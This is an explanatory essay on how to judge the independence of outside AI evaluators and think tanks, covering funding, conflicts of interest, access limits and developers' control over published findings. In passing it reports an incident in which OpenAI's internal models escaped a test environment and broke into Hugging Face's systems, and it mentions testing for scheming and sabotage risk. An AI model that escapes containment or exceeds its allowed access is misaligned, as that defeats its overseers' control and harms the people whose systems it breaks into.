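# Judging the independence of third-party AI evaluators and policy organizations

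## What does independence mean for an AI evaluator or a think tank?

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organization that tests a company's AI models or reviews the company's claims about their safety. A policy organization is a think tank, institute or advocacy group that publishes analysis of AI and recommendations for AI law. Governments rely on both, partly because most struggle to hire and keep people who could do the testing themselves (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). In autumn 2026 Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models), signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The same autumn, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials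 and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too closely tied to the top AI companies.

Suppose a legislator has two reports from different organizations. One concludes that a new model gives an amateur no real help in building a biological weapon, and the other concludes that models of this kind are too dangerous to release. The legislator cannot repeat the work behind either report. The version of the model that the testers used may never have been public, the test questions are secret for good reasons, and few legislative offices employ anyone who could run the tests. So the legislator has to judge the reports partly by who wrote them and what those people stood to gain or lose from their conclusions.

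### Who writes the reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' own risk reports. It has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. Apollo Research is closer to a commercial evaluator. It tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, and also markets a monitoring product called Watcher. Accenture, a large consultancy, agreed in September 2026 to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents as useful experience for the job.

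Governments have their own testers. Brundage and colleagues recount that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then dealt with. Brookings, a Washington think tank, publishes commentary on how such arrangements should work. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is a digital rights advocacy group.

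These categories overlap. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies CDT as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organizations that mostly do or study evaluations. The forum also does some advocacy. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Some of the people making this policy recommendation might do the work themselves. So it helps to ask what kind of claim a document contains before asking what kind of organization published it.

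### Measuring, auditing and recommending

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization running it. "Verification" is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used to train a model. In an audit, a qualified party conducts a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organization meets the applicable standards.

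An evaluator reports whether testers could get a particular version of a model to do a certain thing, using certain tools and a certain amount of effort. If they made little effort, their failure is weak evidence that the model can't do it. An auditor gives a conclusion for others to rely on, which requires a standard to judge against. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and wrote that frontier auditing in their full sense did not exist as of December 2025. The closest examples they cited were work such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which they placed at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. It is therefore fair to ask what standard was used in any report labeled an "audit". Even in finance, where standards are detailed and long established, the public tends to believe that an audit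 guarantees the absence of fraud, which auditors have never promised.

Developers classify third-party assessment differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, leaves out auditing and sorts the rest by function. In confirmation, outsiders check whether the developer's own tests were sound and whether its conclusions follow from them. In robustness work, outsiders use their own methods, as METR and Apollo do. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or extra staff for its internal testing and are not really judging its claims. A company could describe any of these as testing by outside experts.

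Policy analysis covers more than evaluation does. Someone who recommends a licensing law for AI makes a claim about what present models can do, which an evaluator might be able to test. But the recommendation also depends on a forecast of future models, a guess at how companies will respond to the law, and a judgment about how much burden is worth accepting to prevent a given amount of harm. Two honest analysts can accept all the same measurements and still disagree about the law. A funder's or author's preferences can therefore influence a policy paper at more points than they can a test result, and fewer of those points can be checked.

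### Conflict of interest, and two senses of independence

A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes a judgment to others has a secondary interest, such as income or shares, that could distort it. The term describes the person's situation, so someone can have a conflict without having done anything wrong, and can still judge well.

The international code of ethics for accountants, written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), describes two ways a conflict of interest arises: an accountant serves two clients whose interests conflict over the same matter, or the accountant's own interests conflict with the client's. Neither description quite fits an AI evaluator. The developer is often the client, and developer and evaluator may both want a reassuring report, while third parties could lose by it. Auditors face the same problem, so the code separately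 requires independence whenever an accountant gives an opinion that outsiders will use.

IESBA divides independence into independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, is a state of mind in which a person reaches a conclusion without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that someone's integrity, objectivity or skepticism had suffered. This third party need not be an accountant, but must know the relevant facts and have enough experience to weigh them impartially. So neither gossip nor an evaluator's sincere belief that they are unbiased settles whether they appear independent. Outsiders can't observe independence of mind directly, so in practice they can only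 assess appearance, and the third-party test is meant to make that assessment less arbitrary.

### Five threats

The IESBA code then lists five threats to independence. All five apply to AI, though one has to be interpreted more broadly.

A self-interest threat is the danger that a financial or other interest will sway someone's judgment. Owning part of a client is the textbook example, though depending on its fees is more common. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its embedded evaluation, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. IESBA also gives the less obvious example of an accountant who discovers a serious error in the firm's earlier work. An evaluator who realizes that last year's reassuring result came from a broken test faces the same threat, whoever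 paid for the evaluation.

Self-review is the danger that people will go easy on their own previous work, or a colleague's, when a new judgment depends on it. An accountant who installs a client's financial systems should not then certify that they work well. The same problem arises if a biosecurity firm helps a developer design its tests for weapons-related knowledge, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, and the developer asks the firm a year later to confirm that those tests were sound.

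The advocacy threat arises when an accountant promotes a client's or employer's position so far that objectivity suffers, for instance by lobbying for legislation on a client's behalf. A direct parallel would be a consultancy that lobbied for a developer's favorite bill and then judged whether the developer complied with it. The concept fits think tanks and campaign groups less closely, because the position they promote is usually their own. But a group that has spent years calling for a halt to AI development, or for no regulation at all, will find it awkward to publish a result that undermines its position. IESBA accepts that accountants may promote an employer's legitimate aims as long as they say nothing false or misleading. Advocacy becomes a problem when the same person or organization also evaluates the matter in question.

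Familiarity means that a long or close relationship has made someone too sympathetic to the party under review, or too ready to accept its work. One of IESBA's examples is an accountant whose close family member is a director of the client. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi later reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center where some of those employees also work. Gyges (2026) quotes that disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant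 with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

The last threat, intimidation, covers real or perceived pressure that deters someone from acting objectively, even if no one makes an explicit threat. One of IESBA's examples is an accountant who feels pressed to agree with a client because the client has more expertise on the point in question. AI evaluators are normally in a similar position. Anthropic says one aim of its evaluator program is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Until that gap closes, an evaluator who disagrees with the developer's engineers has to wonder who is mistaken.

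A single situation can threaten an evaluator's independence in several ways at once. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a fictional man who leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. Their father has also been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He worries that a harsh report would lose him both the job and any future invitation to evaluate, so he writes a lenient one. The story is exaggerated, but it illustrates threats from self-interest, familiarity and intimidation, all without anyone paying him for a favorable finding.

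When accountants identify a threat, the code requires them to judge whether an informed third party would find it acceptable. If not, they must remove its cause, apply a safeguard or turn down the work. IESBA suggests having a second firm redo part of the job as one safeguard for all five kinds of threat.

Evaluators have set a minimum standard for their own independence. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that embedded evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have no other significant business with them, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also asks for full editorial control and for disclosure and mitigation of possible conflicts of interest. The specific bans mainly address self-interest. They allow an ordinary fee, and they leave friendship and the hope of being invited back to the general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts.

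The five threats also poorly capture confirmation bias and groupthink, which IESBA lists as examples of bias, separately from conflict of interest. A researcher with no money at stake and no friends at any developer can still belong to a circle where everyone already agrees about how dangerous or safe AI is.

### Competence, access and being right

Independence does not settle whether a report is correct. Accountants treat objectivity and competence as separate principles, and Anthropic likewise lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for an evaluator. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, separates doubts about the state of the science from doubts about the field's independence. A historian with no link to any developer would be wholly independent but would lack the expertise to judge whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

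According to Brundage and colleagues, companies know their systems from the inside but lack credibility when they vouch for them, while outsiders who are free of conflicts often cannot see enough to assess the risk. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October 2026 six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This lets METR see more, but it does not make METR more independent and may strain its independence, since Anthropic granted the access and can presumably end it. Access also does not guarantee a good result. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, noted that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) gives the same warning in its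 title.

People with a stake in a question are often right about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded evaluators, and Apollo was, by its own account, taking steps to become one. The paper's central point is that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If Apollo has the timing right, that conclusion follows regardless of its business plans. Similarly, Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients and so has something to gain from finding fault with existing tests, but Syphard may still be right.

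Independence matters because readers have to take most of what evaluators report on trust, whereas they can follow Apollo's argument about timing for themselves. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a repair inside an engine. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI test scores. Much of the evidence will also remain unpublished. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Replication, the usual check in science, may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes are often hard to provide.

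Evaluators make many small decisions that readers don't see, such as which tests to run, how hard to push the model, when to stop, which odd results to investigate and how strongly to word the findings. Even if each choice is defensible, together they can bias the result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. A legislator who reads that testers "found no evidence" of a dangerous capability is trusting them to have looked hard. Whether the testers had a reason not to is one of the few things an outsider can find out about the work.

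## Who pays for AI evaluations, and who chooses the evaluator?

Money is the most obvious reason an evaluator might go easy on a developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICML, examines evaluators' funding using system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. The study matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders.

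The researchers mapped 519 evaluations and found that developers ran 68% of them. Others ran the remaining 166 or so, slightly more than two per card. The researchers describe this outside evaluation as thin. The same evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

The researchers found that a small set of foundations, companies and governments repeatedly backs the outside evaluators. Some repetition would occur by chance. If ten funders each had an equal chance of backing each of twenty evaluations, one funder would probably back four or five and another none. But the concentration the researchers found was significantly greater than chance alone would produce, meaning that random funding would rarely be so uneven.

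This rules out luck, but it doesn't show that funders coordinate or influence findings. Few foundations are interested in testing AI for catastrophic risks, those that are tend to make several grants, and an evaluator with a good record will attract repeat support. Concentration still matters when comparing reports. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its principal supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also thanks both for support. Even if FAR.AI and METR reached the same conclusion about a model through entirely separate work, a legislator shouldn't treat them as wholly unconnected sources.

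Developers write the system cards, so they decide which outside work gets into the map. An evaluator who tests a public model without the developer's help and publishes the result elsewhere won't appear unless the developer cites it. A good deal of work is published outside the cards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML study, covers 248 third-party evaluation sources and 186 developers' release reports, on subjects such as bias, privacy and labor. It found developers' own reporting on these subjects sparse and often superficial. Outsiders may therefore do much more of the testing on social questions than their small share of the testing developers cite would suggest. The 68% figure also counts every evaluation equally, however long it took.

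The funding map covers only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, as its researchers acknowledge. Epoch AI, which builds and runs tests of AI models, publishes a list of its clients but may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. METR names many donors, but part of its money comes through funds that combine gifts from many people, whom METR's list doesn't name. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. One of them makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester who signed it might be unable to publish its own fee. Because of these undisclosed links, funding could be more or less concentrated than the map shows.

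A developer that chose an evaluator and can drop it can put more pressure on it than one that only contributes to its costs. The main arrangements now in use differ in who funds the evaluator, who chooses it, and who can drop it.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessments | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors and governments; developers provide free model access | Donors can stop giving; the developer can end access |
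| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | Presumably either company |
| OpenAI's outside testers | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the tester declines payment | OpenAI or the tester |
| UK and US government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, where access is voluntary; politicians, through budgets and priorities |

### Donations

METR's first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the TED conference organization. METR also names among its funders foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Having many donors protects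 an evaluator's independence as long as no single donor supplies most of the money.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR listed this free access among its conflicting incentives and said that several labs provided it even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them. METR could presumably buy access to released models at the normal price. Developers have more control over access to their unreleased models and offices.

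METR has tightened its rules on gifts. It was previously open to donations from individual lab employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Under the old rule, people with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI could have supplied nearly half the budget of an organization that assesses both. The new rule doesn't mention former employees or outside investors.

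Bak-Coleman objects that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund evaluators, and doubts that routing the money through a charity removes its influence. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were an environmental group. Some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, so they no longer profit personally. Bak-Coleman anticipates this reply but considers it beside the point, because the funding structure remains and the public still has to trust it.

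A foundation that holds shares in an AI company has more to give away when the company does well, even if nobody gets richer. But the direction of any resulting bias is hard to predict. Many donors to AI safety give because they think AI is dangerous, so an evaluator anxious to please them might exaggerate a risk instead of overlooking it. An oil company that funds research on pollution, by contrast, has an obvious preference about the findings. Donors also vary between evaluators. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of FAR.AI's principal supporters, but METR does not name it among its own.

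Donors can also stop giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that draws on tax filings, reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a lab that tests AI safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. The drop in revenue probably looks worse than it was, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full in the year it is promised. A year without a new grant can therefore show almost no revenue while the old one is still paying salaries. At its 2024 rate of spending, Redwood's remaining assets would have lasted about two years. Still, the article traces Redwood's money to a single funding pipeline, and an organization in that position can't easily risk falling out with its funders.

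### Contracts with developers

Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic is the largest announced embedded evaluation described here. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), testing safeguards, and assessing alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend). In the September 2026 announcement, Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. The $1 billion is each company's own planned investment, not Accenture's fee.

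Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, its family of models. Stanciuc adds that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A month after the evaluation deal, Anthropic published criteria under which an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can argue that it meets these criteria because it is a very large firm with many clients and could survive the setback of losing Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic.

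Dependence is a narrow test, though. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, which would be harder if it reported that Claude was unsafe. Its work with OpenAI makes it less reliant on Anthropic but gives it another reason to want businesses to trust AI models. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's stricter condition, which rules out other significant business with the developer.

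OpenAI has spread its outside testing across more organizations. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors direct payment, subsidized use of its models, or both, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what assessors publish.

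The ban on paying by results prevents the crudest kind of influence, but it doesn't stop a developer from withholding the next contract. OpenAI decides whom to invite, and a firm that hopes to test its next model knows this when it words its findings. A developer that dropped a tester straight after a harsh report might attract unwelcome attention. But if the contract is confidential and the developer gives a plausible reason, such as a change in testing priorities, outsiders may never learn why it dropped the tester.

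How much a lost contract hurts depends partly on who owns the evaluator. Irregular, a security firm that assessed GPT-5, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Venture investors expect rapid growth, and very few companies build frontier models, so losing even one of them as a client may be costly for a venture-backed evaluator. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. A rule against evaluators holding equity would not remove this conflict, because Sequoia gains when OpenAI does well even if Irregular owns no OpenAI shares.

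Apollo Research, which assessed OpenAI's o1 model, has different commercial incentives because it sells a monitoring product, Watcher. If enough customers other than AI developers buy Watcher, Apollo will need developers' fees less. But a company that sells protection against misbehaving AI also has a reason to emphasize how often AI misbehaves, which could bias it in the opposite direction from leniency toward developers.

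Nonprofits also take contracts from developers. Epoch AI's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European AI Office, an investment arm of Sequoia and METR. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems for testing models, and hired it again in 2026 to audit the data. That same year, Google DeepMind hired Epoch to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, a test whose development its rival had paid for.

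*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, warns that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred. Whoever pays to develop a test may have a say in what it measures before anyone runs it. The financial stakes can be large. Dave and colleagues list benchmark scores among the things that guide where venture capitalists, companies, governments and foundations put their money. Epoch's range of clients gives it some protection against pressure from any one of them, but readers still need to ask who commissioned a particular test.

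### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither needs fees from developers or grants from donors. Officials decide which risks they study, but both need models to test. CAISI's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, were voluntary, and the UK institute has also relied on developers' cooperation for testing before release. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that dislikes the findings can offer less access next time, or offer it too late to be of much use.

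Politicians influence the institutes in a different way, by setting their budgets and sometimes changing their purpose. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names and put more emphasis on national security. A minister's priorities might keep an institute from examining one danger even if its work on another, such as cyberattacks, is sound. Legal powers can also end. Dave and colleagues note that US policy required developers to report to the government only until 2025. Governments also have an interest in the outcome, since they may want their domestic AI companies to grow or may be buying the models themselves.

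*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways to develop evaluations. A government can lead the work itself, collaborate with contractors, give grants to third parties, or leave the job to AI companies. With contracts and grants, the government can choose the evaluator and use public money to pay for outside expertise. This already happens on a small scale. The UK's AI Security Institute funds METR, and the European AI Office has engaged both METR and Epoch. Because of the UK funding, a finding from METR is not a completely independent check on a finding from the institute.

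### The case for letting developers pay

Testing frontier models takes scarce people and a lot of computing power. METR says it has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI labs to follow developers' increasingly complex safety arguments. In its earlier appeal, it said fundraising was a constraint on recruiting, given what AI companies pay. Donors may not be able to keep up. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year. FAR.AI's $30 million in commitments was enough to expand its research significantly, but is small by comparison. OpenAI similarly defends its own payments by arguing that outside assessment needs to be well funded and sustainable.

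Most outsiders also can't run some tests themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be more capable in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organizations apart from the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skills to do this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its final procedure. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. This is better evidence that evaluators need to work closely with developers than that developers need to pay them, since a reviewer funded by donations could have made the same suggestions if given the same access, although someone still has to pay for weeks of expert time.

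Fairness is another argument for making developers pay. They create the risk and expect to profit from the models, so it is reasonable to charge them for the checks, much as governments often make factories pay to monitor their own pollution. If a foundation pays instead, it spends charitable money on a business expense of some of the world's richest companies, and if the government pays, some of the money comes from taxpayers who never use the product.

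I find no good reply to the fairness argument in the case against developer payment, and it doesn't need one.

All three arguments support spending developers' money on evaluations, but none requires the developer to choose the evaluator. A government levy or a pooled fund could charge developers and let someone else choose. Anthropic largely accepts this, and Stanciuc says the company pays Accenture directly because neither alternative exists yet. That is a fair reason to start with a direct contract, but a weaker reason to keep it once an alternative is available.

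*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* applies nine criteria in two steps to find organizations that are both capable of building an evaluation and suitable to do so. A large consultancy with a commercial stake in the model could easily be capable but unsuitable. A developer could reduce the pressure on an evaluator by signing a multi-year contract that it can't end early, so that the evaluator wouldn't lose its income over one harsh report. The evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer, because it would want the contract renewed.

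Developers also decide whether to commission outside work. The Frontier Model Forum endorses third-party assessment "in appropriate contexts", and where no law requires an assessment, the developer usually judges what is appropriate. Even evaluators that refuse payment depend on developers' decisions. METR takes no fee from Anthropic but needs its permission to work inside the company. Anthropic also chose Accenture and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and in October 2026 it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and several others.

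## How can a developer influence an evaluator it does not pay?

METR can pay its staff without developers' money. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still can't examine an unreleased model or interview an engineer unless the developer agrees. The developer can set conditions for agreeing, which give it some influence over what the evaluator finds and publishes. Only some of these conditions are evident in the finished report.

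### Conditions a developer can set

A developer can refuse to give an evaluator access to a model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly withheld new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until American authorities had tested the models. That request apparently prompted the refusal, and nobody suggested that the companies feared the institute's findings. A refusal usually produces no report, so readers have to notice when an evaluator that normally examines such models has published nothing about a new one.

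More often the developer grants partial access, or sets a narrow scope and a short deadline. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's internal models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator can describe limits like these in its report, and readers learn more from a passage on what it asked for and didn't get than from a long list of what it received.

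A developer can also influence an evaluator by giving it free computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the funding lasts, but a provider's computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. An evaluator may acknowledge the credits in its report, but it is unlikely to mention the experiments it never planned because it expected the credits to run out.

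Non-disclosure agreements can hide the fact that an evaluator is working with a developer. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use code names when discussing the work. A company is unlikely to share an unreleased model on looser terms. But if such a project ends without a publication, outsiders won't learn that it took place. An evaluator's published reports are therefore a selection from its work, and readers can't tell how that selection was made.

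A developer may have some control over what an evaluator publishes, ranging from suggesting changes of wording to blocking a report entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers, who work for METR, made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions. Without these disclosures, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had cut the review, and a veto would have kept both the review and the disclosures from being published.

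METR has also shown readers how a developer's response changed its work. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the same section of an Anthropic risk report. The first covered the report as METR originally received it, and the second took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences, and METR recommended that readers refer to the first. If METR had published only the second, readers would have found it harder to tell what the reviewers thought before Anthropic responded.

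The prospect of not being invited back is the hardest influence to detect. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to their losing access, even if nobody censors them. An evaluator might choose a milder adjective or leave an awkward result for a later paper. Readers can't see either choice in the report, and the evaluator may not be fully aware of making it.

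### Informal pilots

METR's earliest work with developers was subject to several of these conditions. Before it became a separate organization in late 2023, METR was a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team tried out early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people thought of this as auditing. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, describing the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. All of it was under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a decision to release a model.

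METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI let the team test several early versions of GPT-4 but not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). The team never had the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving some problems. Weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions' ability to seek power, so any reassurance from the pilot applied to a weaker model than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the team would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

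### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the negotiations said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

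The companies' replies, as Stan reports them, partly support the anonymous sources' account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its work. It said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms until they are more familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. By its account, it normally takes out confidential details, and evaluators can disclose any large cuts. That is less control than OpenAI described in 2025, when it said it reviewed and approved what its outside assessors published. Terms also vary by contract. Stan mentions one, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the developers' consent.

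Anthropic's distinction between new and established evaluators is defensible, because a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand an unfamiliar system or to publish something sensitive without realizing it. But a newcomer has more to lose from a quarrel, because it has no record with the developer and probably hopes for more work. Accenture would presumably count as new under Anthropic's description, so Anthropic may have the most control over the reports of the evaluator it also pays.

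On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that the METR team in its offices would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that the company couldn't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, because Amodei had promised evaluators freedom over their key findings, and a developer can keep that promise while removing the evidence behind them.

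There is no outside rule for where a developer should draw this line. When Anthropic announced the Accenture contract in September, it said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each evaluator therefore has to negotiate with the developer, which controls the access the evaluator needs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest published test of these terms was a study of how much AI is speeding up AI development. If the speedup is large enough, governments and AI companies may have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. For eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, METR employees worked inside Anthropic, with combined hours equal to two or three full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed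 internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

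The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

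From these figures alone, a reader could argue for almost no acceleration or for nearly a tripling. METR had seen more evidence than it could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. The removed material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

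Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, and the motive could be safety as well as commercial interest, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research might help others do the same. But on this question, the best evidence consists largely of trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, had warned that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A developer hiding something embarrassing could have given the same reason for the same cuts.

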